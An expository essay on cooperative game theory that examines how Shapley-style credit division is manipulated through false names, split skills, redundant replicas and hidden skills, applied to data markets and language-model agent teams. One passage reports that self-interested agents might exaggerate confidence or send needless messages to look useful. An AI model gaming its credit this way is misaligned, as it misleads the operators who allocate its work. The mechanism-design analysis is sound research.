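# Genuine Copies and False Names When a Coalition Divides Its Value

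## Dividing a coalition's value, and the ways one participant becomes several

When people, firms or computer programs earn something together, they need a rule for dividing it. Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such rules. A rule starts with a list of players and the amount each group of them could earn on its own, and uses these to calculate a payment for every player. Textbooks take the list as given, which is harmless in a parliament or a joint venture, where everybody knows who the parties are.

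On the internet, one participant can create many identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) considers companies that form temporary alliances online to fill large orders. It shows that under several standard rules for dividing a coalition's value, a company can earn more by posing as two. Markets for training data have the same weakness. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes how a seller can split a dataset across accounts, submit the valuable examples twice, or submit paraphrases of them as new.

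A second participant from the same source can also be genuine. A software agent with too much work can start a copy of itself, and if the copy finishes jobs that would otherwise have waited, the group earns more. Whoever divides the proceeds has to decide which of these extra participants count as players. The word "duplicate" is little help because it covers very different cases.

A *name* is an identity under which someone reports to the mechanism that divides the value. An *owner* is the person, firm or agent that controls one or more names and collects their payments. A *false name* is an extra name that brings no new resource. It is a *split* if it divides what the owner already had among several names, and a *redundant replica* if it presents the same resource a second time. A *productive copy* is a duplicate that raises the value the group can produce.

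### The definitions, worked on a client and an agent

A client C has a supply of jobs, each worth 1 when completed, but cannot do them. An agent A can do one job at a time but has no jobs of its own. Each earns 0 alone, and together they earn 1.

That description is a *coalitional game*, which consists of a set of players N and a function v that gives the value each subset of players, or coalition, can produce together. Here v({C}) = v({A}) = 0 and v({C, A}) = 1. Using a single number for each coalition assumes that the players measure their gains in something like money that they can transfer to one another, and that a coalition can secure its amount whatever the outsiders do, as Shapley (1967) spelled out in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*.

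A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is how much the coalition's value increases when the player joins. For player i and coalition S, this is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). A's marginal contribution is 1 − 0 = 1 to {C} and 0 to the empty coalition.

The *Shapley value* pays each player its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of joining. C and A can arrive in two orders, and whoever comes second adds 1, so each receives 1/2. With n players the formula is

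φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Lloyd Shapley derived this division in 1953 from a short list of conditions, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out. The payments add up to v(N). Two players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same, and a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Finally, the payments in the sum of two games are the sums of the payments in each. No other division meets all these conditions.

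The *Banzhaf value* averages the same marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, without regard to order:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

A can join two coalitions of others, the empty one and {C}. It adds 0 to the first and 1 to the second, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. The two measures can differ when there are more players. If three players are all indispensable to a prize of 1, each has four coalitions of others to join but adds value to only one. Each therefore has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3, and the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the prize unallocated. The Banzhaf value is best known as a measure of voting power. As *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains, it depends on the number of ways in which a voter can swing the outcome, and a count of swings need not add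 up to the money available.

The *core* is the set of divisions that no subset of players could improve on by leaving. For C and A, it contains every division of the 1 that gives neither player less than 0. In some games the core is empty, as in Serrano's example of a vote among three players in which any two can win 1. To keep any pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the total would have to be at least 3/2, but there is only 1 to share. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of where free bargaining could settle and the Shapley value as a recommendation that people who contribute more should receive more, while granting that this may oversimplify.

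### A appears twice

A can appear under two names, A1 and A2, in several ways, and payments move in different directions depending on which way it uses. We assume throughout that the mechanism has the correct value of what each coalition can produce, so no participant can successfully claim a skill it lacks.

One way for a participant to become several is to split its skills between names. Suppose each job takes two skills, such as writing a program and testing it, and A has both. A registers one skill under the name A1 and the other under A2. No job gets done unless C, A1 and A2 are all present, so the last to arrive adds 1 and the other two add nothing. Each comes last in two of the six possible orders and receives 1/3. A's two names together collect 2/3, up from the 1/2 that A earned under one name, and C drops to 1/3. The work is unchanged, but A now has two vetoes over it instead of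 one.

Yokoo and colleagues use a game of this form, with three skills that are all necessary, as the basis for a general theorem about splitting. Burnat and Davidson give a version with two data providers, in which a provider who splits raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3. They note that such complementary pieces occur naturally in machine learning, where one provider may own both halves of a translation pair.

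A redundant replica has the opposite effect here. Let A1 and A2 be two presentations of one worker, who can still do only one job at a time. C with either name produces 1, and C with both produces 1. C adds nothing if it arrives first and 1 otherwise, which averages to 2/3. A1 adds something only in the order C, A1, A2, so it receives 1/6, and so does A2. A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because C now needs only one of the two names. A does even worse in the core, where the only division gives C everything. If either name received a positive amount, C and the other name would have less than 1 between them and could do better by leaving together.

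Whether redundant names hurt their owner depends on the game. They do in this one because A is worth nothing without C. Many games instead have diminishing returns, meaning that a player adds no more to a large coalition than to a smaller one inside it. For those games, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that a redundant replica never lowers its owner's total under the Shapley value, and they give a small example in which one raises that total.

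With a productive copy, A2 is a second worker who can do another of C's jobs while A1 is busy, so C produces 1 with one of A's names and 2 with both. C adds 0, 1 or 2 depending on whether it arrives first, second or third, for an average of 1. Each of A's names adds 1 whenever C is already there, which happens in half of the orders, so each name receives 1/2. A's total and C's payment both double to 1, so A and C still receive half each of the total value, which is now 2.

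| What A does | Value of the whole group | C receives | Each of A's names receives | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one name | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Splits two necessary skills over two names | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Adds a redundant second name | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Adds a productive copy | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

One formula produces every row. Shapley worked out the case of a landlord who owns a cornfield but does not work on it, and peasants who own no land. Let f(k) be the crop that k peasants can raise on the field. If everyone arrives in random order, the landlord is equally likely to arrive after any number of peasants, from none to all, and adds f(k) if k of them are already there. The landlord's payment is therefore the average of f(0), f(1) and so on up to the full workforce. Here C takes the landlord's place and A's two names take the peasants' places. Since f(0) is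 0, C receives (f(1) + f(2))/3, and A keeps the rest of f(2), which is (2f(2) − f(1))/3.

A's total therefore rises with what its two names can do together and falls with what one of them can do without the other. A split leaves f(2) at 1 but lowers f(1) to 0, so A gains. A redundant replica leaves both at 1, and A's total reflects that one of its two workers is dispensable. A productive copy raises f(2) to 2, which more than offsets C's ability to manage with either worker alone. Copies that add something but less than a full job fall between the last two rows of the table.

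### Who controls the second name, and what it adds

The formulas contain no term for ownership. If A1 and A2 belonged to two strangers, every individual payment in the table would be the same. Only the last column would lose its meaning, because nobody would collect the sum.

In another of Shapley's examples, some traders hold one right-hand glove each and others hold one left-hand glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. When there is one right glove and two left gloves, the holder of the right glove receives about 0.667 and each of the other two receives about 0.167. These are the same payments as in the redundant row, but all three traders are separate people and nobody has cheated. The two left-glove holders even have a reason to pretend to be one person. Yokoo and colleagues use a game with the same payments to show that two agents with interchangeable skills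 can raise their joint pay from 1/3 to 1/2 by colluding and posing as a single agent.

Calling something a duplicate therefore conflates two questions, who controls the second name and whether the group can produce more with what that name brings than it could before. The comparison has to be with what the group could produce before the split, because once A has split its skills, removing A2 destroys the whole value. A test that only deletes a name and measures the loss would count both halves of the split as productive. But A already had both skills under one name, so the split adds no resource the group lacked, and the value stays at 1.

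The answers can combine in every possible way.

| | The second name adds nothing | The second name adds value |
|---|---|---|
| **Same owner** | A data seller opens a second account and submits the same dataset again | An overloaded software agent starts a copy that takes over waiting tasks |
| **Different owners** | Two unrelated sellers hold identical data | Two equally able peasants work the same landlord's field |

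Most research on manipulation concerns the seller with two accounts. This category includes both splits and redundant replicas, which can move the owner's total in opposite directions, as the table of payments showed. Yokoo and colleagues define false names purely as splits, with each skill under one name only, and leave multiple copies of the same skill to future work. Han and colleagues study only replicas, which they define as adding nothing to any coalition that already contains the original.

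The idea of software agents that copy themselves is old. *Agent Cloning* (Shehory, Sycara and colleagues, 1998) proposed it as a remedy for overload and supported the proposal with simulations. Under this proposal, an agent that lacks the resources for its tasks may clone itself, pass tasks to others, merge with another agent or die. A clone needs spare computing capacity to be productive. If it shared the original's overloaded processor and got no extra work done, it would be equivalent to A's redundant second name, even though a second program was running.

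Two unrelated sellers with identical data are a difficult case. Suppose each has separately collected the same public records, and C wants them to train a model that gains nothing from a second copy. Either seller alone would receive 1/2 from C. With both in the market, the Shapley value pays them 1/6 each, although neither has done anything to deserve a penalty. If the mechanism mistook them for one owner with two accounts, counted them as a single player and divided that player's 1/2 evenly, they would get 1/4 each, and the increase would come out of C's share. A mechanism whose only input is the data and the account labels cannot choose between these treatments on grounds of ownership because, as Burnat and Davidson point out, its input is the same whether one provider controls both accounts or two independent providers submit the same data.

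The peasants are as interchangeable as the two sellers, but a second peasant may still bring in more corn. When a job can use two workers, their being alike is not evidence that one is redundant.

Evidence behaves much like labour. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts write different and detailed arguments for the same prediction, but all of them took it from a single credit-rating report. Each group has three people and three reports, but only the first has three pieces of evidence. Bara counts a new report Z as an empty addition if, given the reports R already in hand, it carries no further information about the unknown fact Θ, or I(Θ; Z | R) = 0. The test does not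 depend on who wrote Z or how it is worded, since even near-identical reports can rest on independent observations. A second report from the same source can still add information, because two readers may take different things from the same document, so contribution is often a matter of degree.

### Which names count as players

There are four main views on how to treat a new name, and they differ in whether they consider what the name contributes, who is behind it, or neither. The simplest considers neither and counts every name as a player. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) applies the Shapley value in this way to a team of language-model agents, with each agent as a player and the team's performance as the value. The second, a method that Yokoo and colleagues examine, considers only contribution. It counts skills and resources instead of names and gives each owner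 the sum of what its skills earn. The third also focuses on contribution, but pays nothing extra for redundant contributions. Han and colleagues call this requirement replication robustness: an owner who submits redundant replicas under extra names must not end up with a larger total. The fourth mainly considers who, or what source, is behind the name. It groups names by owner or origin and treats each group as one player, as Burnat and Davidson do with clusters of submissions that the available evidence links together.

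## The first view: counting every name as a player

On the simplest of the four views, everyone who reports to the mechanism is a player. The mechanism pays every name its Shapley value and needs no information about who owns what.

Much of the case for this view comes from the conditions that define the Shapley value. Names that contribute equally receive equal payments, and the payments add up to the full value. A name that adds nothing receives nothing, which prevents the crudest abuse. Suppose A keeps its real name and opens ten more with no skills behind them. The ten receive 0, and A and C still receive 1/2 each. If the mechanism instead divided the proceeds equally among the names, A's eleven names would collect 11/12. This condition does not protect against redundant replicas, which do receive a payment, as the earlier table showed.

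Counting every name as a player also avoids inquiries into ownership, which are expensive and can mistake two independent people for one. Two peasants who work equally well in the same field have a good claim to equal pay, whether they are strangers, brothers or employees of one contractor. A mechanism that paid them according to such ties would first have to find out about the ties.

Finally, a productive copy earns something for its work. When A's second worker completes a job that would otherwise have waited, A's total rises from 1/2 to 1. If the mechanism did not count the copy and A's total stayed at 1/2, A would have no reason to start it, and C would lose its share of the second job. This view also doesn't require anyone to define a copy. The same calculation applies to two programs running the same model and to two people with the same training, which helps when people disagree about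 where one agent ends and another begins.

### Shapley credit among language-model agents

Two recent systems assign Shapley credit to language-model agents in this way. The first, SALE, from *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, chooses one of four agents to carry out each task. The agents run on Qwen3 language models, which anyone can download, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

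Every agent bids for a task by writing a short plan. SALE estimates the plan's cost from its length and the agent's price. It estimates the plan's value from its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and from the scores of all four agents, including the one that wrote it. The plan with the best balance of value and cost wins provisionally. Cheaper agents can then study winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and bid again. The final winner does the work.

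The four agents are the players in the Shapley calculation. A coalition's value is the accuracy SALE achieves when only that coalition's members can bid, judge plans or contribute to the shared memory. The researchers tested SALE on 753 search and coding tasks, sorted by how long skilled people take to solve them. The table gives each agent's percentage of the total credit for the easiest and hardest coding tasks.

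| Coding tasks, by human solution time | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds, without memory | 23.2 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| Up to 6 seconds, with memory | 26.2 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes, without memory | 0.0 | 9.6 | 24.6 | 65.8 |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes, with memory | 9.3 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 30.4 |

On easy tasks the four agents earn similar credit, since any of them can usually solve them. On the hardest tasks the largest agent earns about two thirds of the credit without memory, but less than a third with memory. Memory lets the smaller agents do more without the largest one, so its marginal contribution makes up less of the total. The largest agent has not become worse, and the accuracy of the whole system rises from 24.1% to 26.1%.

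Credit also differs from workload. By the end of the tests, the smallest agent had done only about 5% of the coding tasks, yet its share of the credit ranged from 9% to 26% depending on difficulty. Its judgments helped the others, since accuracy on coding tasks fell from 61.1% to 58.2% when the researchers removed only its vote from the jury. A system that credited agents per completed task would leave out that contribution. This is probably the experiment's best practical argument for Shapley credit.

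The second system addresses a different problem, which is that teams of agents often include more members than they need. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, treats each available agent as a player with a profile of skills, such as planning, coding or verification. The value of a coalition C on a task x is its expected net utility:

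U(C | x) = E[Q − λ₂L − λ₃R − λ₄D] − Σ cᵢ

Here Q is the quality of the result, L is delay, R is the risk of errors or unsafe actions, and D is duplicated work. The weights λ reflect how much each problem matters to the system's operator, and cᵢ is the cost of using agent i. Each agent's credit is its Shapley value in this game, so an agent that does good work at a high cost gets less credit than it would for quality alone. Eslami proposes predicting these credits and using the predictions to decide which agents to contact.

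The evidence comes from a simulation of eight artificial agents on 500 tasks, with no real language models. A simple procedure kept adding the agent that helped most until the improvement no longer covered that agent's cost. It achieved 99.5% of the best possible utility with about two agents per task, compared with 38.8% when all eight were used. In one task that Eslami examined in detail, agents whose main skill suited the task earned roughly ten times as much credit as agents whose skills a stronger teammate already covered.

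The simulation also shows a problem with the promise to distribute all the value. Shapley credits add up to what the full list of players produces together. Here all eight agents together produced an average utility of 0.262, while the best team for each task averaged 0.675, so the credits divide much less than the best team would produce. When extra names reduce the total, the mechanism has to select a team before it divides the value.

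Neither system addresses how to divide credit between two instances of one model. SALE's Shapley analysis has one agent of each size. Its value function measures accuracy on individual tasks, so a second instance that only helped the system clear a backlog faster would get no credit. When every name counts as a player, a copy gets credit for its work only if the value function measures that work.

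Eslami comes closest to the question in remarking that a second verifier's value may depend heavily on whether a first one is already active. Eslami also notes that two verifiers can complement each other on some tasks. One experiment makes the agents' skills increasingly similar, but it measures how well the procedure selects a team, not how credit is divided among similar agents. In the main simulation, an identical second agent cannot improve a team's quality, because quality depends on the team's best member at each skill. At the simulation's prices, adding an exact duplicate to a team of one would lower net utility by about 0.056.

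The two systems are not equally vulnerable to false names. In the SALE experiments, the researchers chose the four agents and used the credits only as a measurement, so nobody could make money by registering twice. Eslami suggests using credits to set prices when agents belong to different providers, and a provider would then have a reason to care how many names it had. Eslami warns that self-interested agents might avoid difficult tasks, exaggerate their confidence or send unnecessary messages to look useful, but does not mention that an agent might register under two names.

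### No rule of this kind is safe from splitting

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule for dividing value can have all three of these desirable properties: it rewards equally any two agents who contribute the same to every coalition, it distributes all the value, and it is false-name-proof, meaning that no owner can gain by reporting the same resources under more names.

The proof needs only the split row of the earlier payment table. Every name is indispensable both before and after the split, so equal treatment and full distribution force payments of 1/2 each before it and 1/3 each after it. No formula that satisfies both conditions can remove A's gain.

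The proof does not use the other conditions that define the Shapley value, so it also applies to the nucleolus, a standard division that minimizes the largest complaint of any coalition. Yokoo and colleagues show that the nucleolus gives the same payments as the Shapley value in both games, so A gains just as much.

Burnat and Davidson prove a similar result for training data. Their players are the accounts that submit data, and a coalition's value is how much a model's performance improves when it trains on the coalition's data. They show that no mechanism can both pay every account its exact Shapley value in the reported game and prevent providers from gaining by splitting. This holds even if extra data never makes the model worse and every coalition's value is either 0 or 1.

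This theorem is narrower than the older one because it excludes only exact Shapley payments, whereas Yokoo and colleagues exclude every rule that shares two of the Shapley value's properties. It matters in practice because data sellers can choose how to divide their datasets among accounts. Burnat and Davidson present it as a limit on the Shapley value, not as a reason to abandon it. They think the mistake is treating reported accounts as the players when sellers decide how many accounts there are.

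A mechanism can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the three properties, but each option has a drawback. The Banzhaf value gives up full distribution. If A splits into two names, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so A's total stays at 1/2. With three names, it falls to 3/8. But the split into two also cuts C's payment from 1/2 to 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the value undistributed. If the mechanism then scales up the payments to total 1, each name receives 1/3 and A is back at 2/3. The mechanism could instead treat A and C unequally from the start because A brings more skills, as the second view does by counting skills instead of names.

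C loses 1/6 when A splits into two names, although neither the work nor A's power to stop it has changed. A defender of the first view might reply that the split is not an abuse. If one person wrote the programs and another tested them, few people would object to their receiving 1/3 each, with 1/3 for C. All three would be indispensable, and A's names are indispensable too. But two independent people can refuse to cooperate separately, while A makes both decisions and could already withhold both skills under one name. If names are free, pay under this view depends on how many each participant opens.

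### How much a split is worth

Burnat and Davidson also calculate the gain when a project needs every one of n players and one of them splits into k names. Before the split, each player receives 1/n. Afterwards there are n + k − 1 names, all of them indispensable, and the owner who split collects k of the equal payments. Its total is k/(n + k − 1), so its pay has grown by a factor of

nk/(n + k − 1).

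When n = 2, using two names raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 4/3, and using three raises it to 3/4, a factor of 1.5. If one of five indispensable partners uses two names, its share rises from 1/5 to 1/3, a factor of about 1.67. As k grows, the owner's share approaches the whole value, but each new name adds less than the one before, so even a small fee per name would eventually make further splitting unprofitable.

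The other players can do the same. If C can also divide its side of the work into necessary parts and opens as many names as A, each owner's share returns to 1/2. Everyone is then paid as before, though the mechanism has a longer list to process. A participant who does not add names when the others do is worse off.

The formula requires the parts to be complementary, meaning that they are worth more together than separately. Suppose A splits into two names that still produce 1 with C when both are present. Let a be what C can produce with A1 alone, and b what it can produce with A2 alone. Averaging over the six orders of arrival gives

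A's total = (4 − a − b)/6.

This is more than 1/2 only when a + b is less than 1. If C needs both parts, a and b are 0 and A's total rises to 2/3. If each name can complete half of the job independently, a and b are both 1/2 and A's total stays at 1/2. If either name can do the whole job, a and b are both 1 and A's total falls to 1/3.

Unlike A, a data provider can usually produce something useful without the others. Burnat and Davidson tested this with eight providers, each holding 60 examples from the same artificial classification problem. One provider divided its examples among several accounts without copying any. Its Shapley pay rose by a factor of 1.37 with two accounts, 1.60 with three and 1.78 with four. For eight indispensable providers, the formula gives factors of 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91.

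The smaller gains make sense, since a model can learn much without any one of the eight providers. The gains still suggest that splitting can raise a provider's pay even when the strict condition for A's game does not hold. One likely reason is that a provider with more accounts takes more of the early places in the random orders, when the model has been trained on little data and each new batch helps most. The Shapley value still rewarded splitting less than equal pay per account, under which three accounts multiplied the provider's pay by 2.40.

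### A split and a productive copy change different things

Both impossibility theorems compare two reports of the same resources. The available value is the same in both reports, so whatever A gains by splitting comes out of C's share.

A productive copy changes the resources, and A and C both earn more because there is more to divide. The theorems don't cover that change, so they give no reason to think that A's copy earns too much, nor do they show that its share is right. They show only that a rule with the first view's main advantages will also reward some owners for splitting what they already had.

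## The second view: counting skills and resources instead of names

If A earns more by opening more names, a mechanism could pay for skills and resources instead of names. Yokoo and colleagues developed this idea in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. They point out that such a mechanism needs more information than the usual description of a game provides. That description gives the value of {C, A} but not what C could produce with only part of A, so it can't show what happens when A splits.

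They therefore define value over skills, which can be abilities or resources such as machines. T is the set of all skills that anyone might have, and v(S) is what a set of skills S can produce. The value of a group of agents is the value of all the skills its members hold. Each agent reports its skills. The mechanism treats every reported skill as a player, calculates a payment for each, and gives each agent the total for the skills it reported.

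In the split game, three skills are necessary: C's supply of jobs, A's ability to write programs, and A's ability to test them. Each skill's share is 1/3, so A collects 2/3 whether it reports its two skills under one name or two.

Names never affect an agent's total payment, because the calculation uses only the set of reported skills, not who reported them. If A moves a skill from one name to another, the set stays the same, so each skill's payment and A's total stay the same. This is true of any rule for dividing value among the skills, not only the Shapley value. Collusion doesn't help either, because two agents who pose as one still report the same skills between them.

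The impossibility theorem still applies, and this rule gives up equal treatment of agents. When A uses one name, A and C are both indispensable and both worthless alone, yet A receives twice as much as C. Even before A splits, C's share is already lower by the 1/6 that C lost under the first view when A split. Anyone who thinks shares should follow bargaining power will find this odd, since A's single veto is no stronger than C's.

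Economists have found a similar obstacle. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) shows that a rule that divides all the value and ignores the players' labels cannot be proof against both merging and splitting. The proof uses a two-player game in which one player can produce 3 alone, the other can produce 1 alone, and together they produce 6. The larger player might be a merger of three out of four identical players, who produce 1 each unless all four are present. Equal treatment gives each of the four 3/2, so the merged player should receive 9/2. But the larger player might instead be a merger of two players from a different three-player game, in which the same kind of reasoning gives each player 2, so it should receive 4. The two-player game is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only its values must get one of them wrong, whereas a rule that also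 uses a list of the players' skills can distinguish them.

### Deciding what counts as one skill

The list T now determines the shares, as names did before. A receives 1/2 if T counts A's work as one necessary skill, 2/3 if it lists writing and testing separately, and 3/4 if it adds a third necessary skill, such as documentation. A would have received the same shares under the first view by using one, two or three names. But the designer of the mechanism draws up T, so A can't lengthen it by registering another account. A still has a reason to argue for dividing its own work into many skills and C's into few.

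Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, illustrate what drawing up such a list involves. They value the parts of an "agent skill", their term for a set of instructions, examples and scripts that a language-model agent loads before a task. They use the values to find out which parts to keep, shorten or delete, not to pay anyone. They had to decide where one part ends and the next begins, and chose to count each top-level list item and each accompanying file as one part. Some parts are useless without others, as an instruction to run a script is without the script, so their method scores only combinations in which every part has what it needs.

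Measuring the value of each combination also takes a lot of computation. Yokoo and colleagues assume that the designer knows v. Li and colleagues calculate that for a file with 50 parts, a straightforward estimate using only ten orders of adding the parts would take 40,800 runs of the agent on 40 tasks. Their shortcuts reduce the number of runs more than tenfold. Crediting whole agents, as Eslami does, leaves far fewer players to evaluate.

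Counting resources can also change who deserves to be paid. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) study votes in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. They treat this as a special case of the skill model, with weight as the resource, but they pay players according to their voting power. Suppose there are three players of weight 2, and one splits into two names of weight 1. The split raises that player's Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/2 if the quota is 6, lowers it to 1/6 if the quota is 5, and leaves it unchanged if the quota is 4. In any such game, splitting in two can at most double a player's power.

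If each unit of weight were a player instead, the six units would be interchangeable and receive 1/6 each, so every owner would receive 1/3 at any of the three quotas, split or not. With weights of 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the player with a weight of 1 never makes the difference between winning and losing, and the ordinary Shapley value gives it nothing. If the units are the players, however, each of the five receives 1/5, including the one this player owns. That unit matters only when it joins three of the others, which cannot happen if the large players always vote with their whole weight. A rule that gives nothing to a useless skill can therefore still give something to a useless owner.

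### Identical skills and declared copies

Yokoo and colleagues assume that every skill is unique, so no two agents have the same one. They explain in a footnote that this only simplifies the notation. The model can still represent duplicates, because identical skills can carry different labels. If two people can test programs, the list contains testing-1 and testing-2, and v is defined so that either one suffices.

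A's productive copy fits the model the same way, with the two workers listed as work-1 and work-2. A collects 1 in total, as under the first view, but now it doesn't matter whether the copy has its own name.

Labels can't establish that there are two workers. A might have only one worker and report it as work-1 under the name A1 and as work-2 under A2. The paper excludes this case because it does not allow false names to share a skill. A second footnote leaves declared "copies" of a skill to future work.

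No later paper appears to have taken up that suggestion within this model. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008), a sequel by much of the same team, still assumes that skills are unique. The voting games of Aziz and colleagues have interchangeable units, but a player can only divide the weight it has. In *Coalitional Skill Games* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2008), a coalition can complete a task if its members cover the required skills. *It's Not Whom You Know* (2019) uses the same kind of game and explicitly allows several players to hold the same skill. A coalition's value is the total weight of the tasks it can complete, and each task counts once, so a second tester adds nothing. These games can therefore describe a redundant worker but not one who helps clear a backlog, unless the list gives each job and each worker a separate label.

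The closest treatment of identical units is in research on cost sharing. In Sprumont (2005), *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, each agent requests a whole number of units of some good. The method treats every unit as a player, uses the Shapley value to set its price, and charges each agent for the units it consumes. Sprumont proves that this is the only method with the following three properties: the charges for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the separate charges, an agent whose demand never adds to the cost pays nothing, and nobody can gain by splitting or merging demands. In a variant of the result for goods that are perfect substitutes, what a group of agents pays for them depends only on the group's total consumption of them.

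This is very close to a theory of countable copies, except that Sprumont's units are demands. Someone who invents an extra unit of demand gets a larger bill, but inventing an extra unit of labour may bring a larger payment, so the mechanism needs some protection against false claims of labour.

Yokoo and colleagues assume that an agent cannot claim a skill it lacks, because the coalition will discover the lie when it asks the agent to apply the skill. That is reasonable for an agent that claims it can test programs but can't. A false copy is harder to catch, since A's one worker can do any job that either name receives, and C discovers the lie only if it calls on both names at once. A client with one job at a time would never discover it. The assumption fits data even less well, because a dataset submitted twice works both times.

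### Hiding a skill

The threat of exposure deters an agent from claiming too much, but not from claiming too little. Suppose C has a single job and A has two workers, either of whom could do it. If A reports both, it receives 1/3, as it did with a redundant second name. If A hides one of them, the two reported skills are both necessary, and A receives 1/2. Yokoo and colleagues show that the incentive to hide a worker is stronger under the nucleolus, where A receives 0 for reporting both workers and 1/2 for reporting one.

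Under the first view, two owners of interchangeable skills could gain just as much by posing as one. The skill-based rule makes this disguise useless, but A can get the same 1/2 by not reporting one of its workers. Reporting both gives C an alternative to the first worker, so A competes with itself. Hiding the second worker doesn't hurt the group in this example because that worker would have been idle. But A could also gain by hiding a worker who would have added a little, and the group would then lose that work.

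Friedman and Moulin (1995) describe the same conflict in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. They show that no method with the first two of Sprumont's properties can both charge average cost when all goods are alike and guarantee that an agent who demands more never pays less. Sprumont's method of counting units charges average cost in that case, so it can't offer the guarantee. When the method divides earnings instead of costs, an agent may contribute more and receive less, which is A's complaint.

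Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, study agents who bring both a demand and a technology to the group. An agent can pretend that its technology is worse than it is. In the class of methods they examine, an agent acting under one name never gains from this, but an agent who splits its demand between two names may gain by understating the technology of one of them. Only one method in the class resists manipulation of both demand and technology, and it never pays agents for contributing technology. Bahel and Trudeau conclude that a planner who wants to reward such contributions without allowing manipulation must monitor production perfectly.

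### Making it unprofitable to hide

Yokoo and colleagues propose the *anonymity-proof core*. For every set of skills that agents might report, the designer chooses a division from the core of the game among those skills, coordinating the choices so that no agent ever receives more by reporting fewer skills. Yokoo and colleagues prove that the divisions that qualify are exactly those that distribute all the value, do not depend on names, give no coalition a reason to leave, and let no one gain by hiding skills, using false names or colluding.

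This solution is severe when A has two workers and C has one job. If A reports both workers, the core gives everything to C. If A reports only one, the core allows any division between A and C, but the designer has to choose the division that gives A nothing, because otherwise A would hide a worker. An honest agent who has only one worker therefore also receives nothing, even though C needs that worker to fill the job.

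Yokoo and colleagues found an example with four skills in which no suitable set of choices exists, even though the core is non-empty for every possible set of skills. They also defined a weaker version that always exists, but under it some coalition may prefer to leave. In *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2006), Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues developed a version of the nucleolus that always exists, selects a single division and gives symmetric skills equal shares.

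The *anonymity-proof Shapley value* of Ohta and colleagues is gentler. The designer first calculates the Shapley value sh(t) of every skill t in the full list T, as if all possible skills were present. These values serve as fixed weights. When agents report a smaller set S, the mechanism divides v(S) in proportion to the weights, so a skill s receives

v(S) × sh(s) / Σ sh(t),

where the sum runs over the skills t in S. In the example the weights are 2/3 for the jobs and 1/6 for each worker. If A reports both workers, it receives 1/3 as before. If it reports one, its share is 1/6 out of a total weight of 5/6, which is 1/5.

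| Rule, with one job and two interchangeable workers | A reports both | A reports one |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the reported skills | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Nucleolus of the reported skills | 0 | 1/2 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Hiding a skill never benefits A under this rule, as long as extra skills never reduce the value to be shared. Reporting another skill adds the same weight to A's total and to the total for everyone. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction no greater than 1 cannot lower it, so A's share of the value doesn't fall.

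Ohta and colleagues show that the rule cannot guarantee that a useless skill earns nothing. Suppose four skills a, b, c and d produce 1 if they include both a and b or both c and d. If agents report only a, b and d, then d is useless, so a and b must receive the whole 1 between them. Someone who owns a, b and c could get that 1 by hiding c, so the rule must give them at least 1 for reporting all three when d is also present. The same argument applies to an owner of any three skills. Adding the four cases counts each skill three times, so the payments would have to total at least 4/3, but there is only 1 to share.

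The anonymity-proof Shapley value therefore pays for some skills that are useless alongside the skills actually present but would be useful if every possible skill were present. In randomly generated games with 3 to 12 possible skills, Ohta and colleagues found that its payments differed from those of the ordinary Shapley value by only about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

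### When copies cost nothing to make

Both solutions require the designer to fix the list of possible skills before anyone reports. Yokoo and colleagues regard this as a mild requirement, since the list is only an upper bound and can include skills that nobody has. That upper bound is hard to determine for a program that can copy itself.

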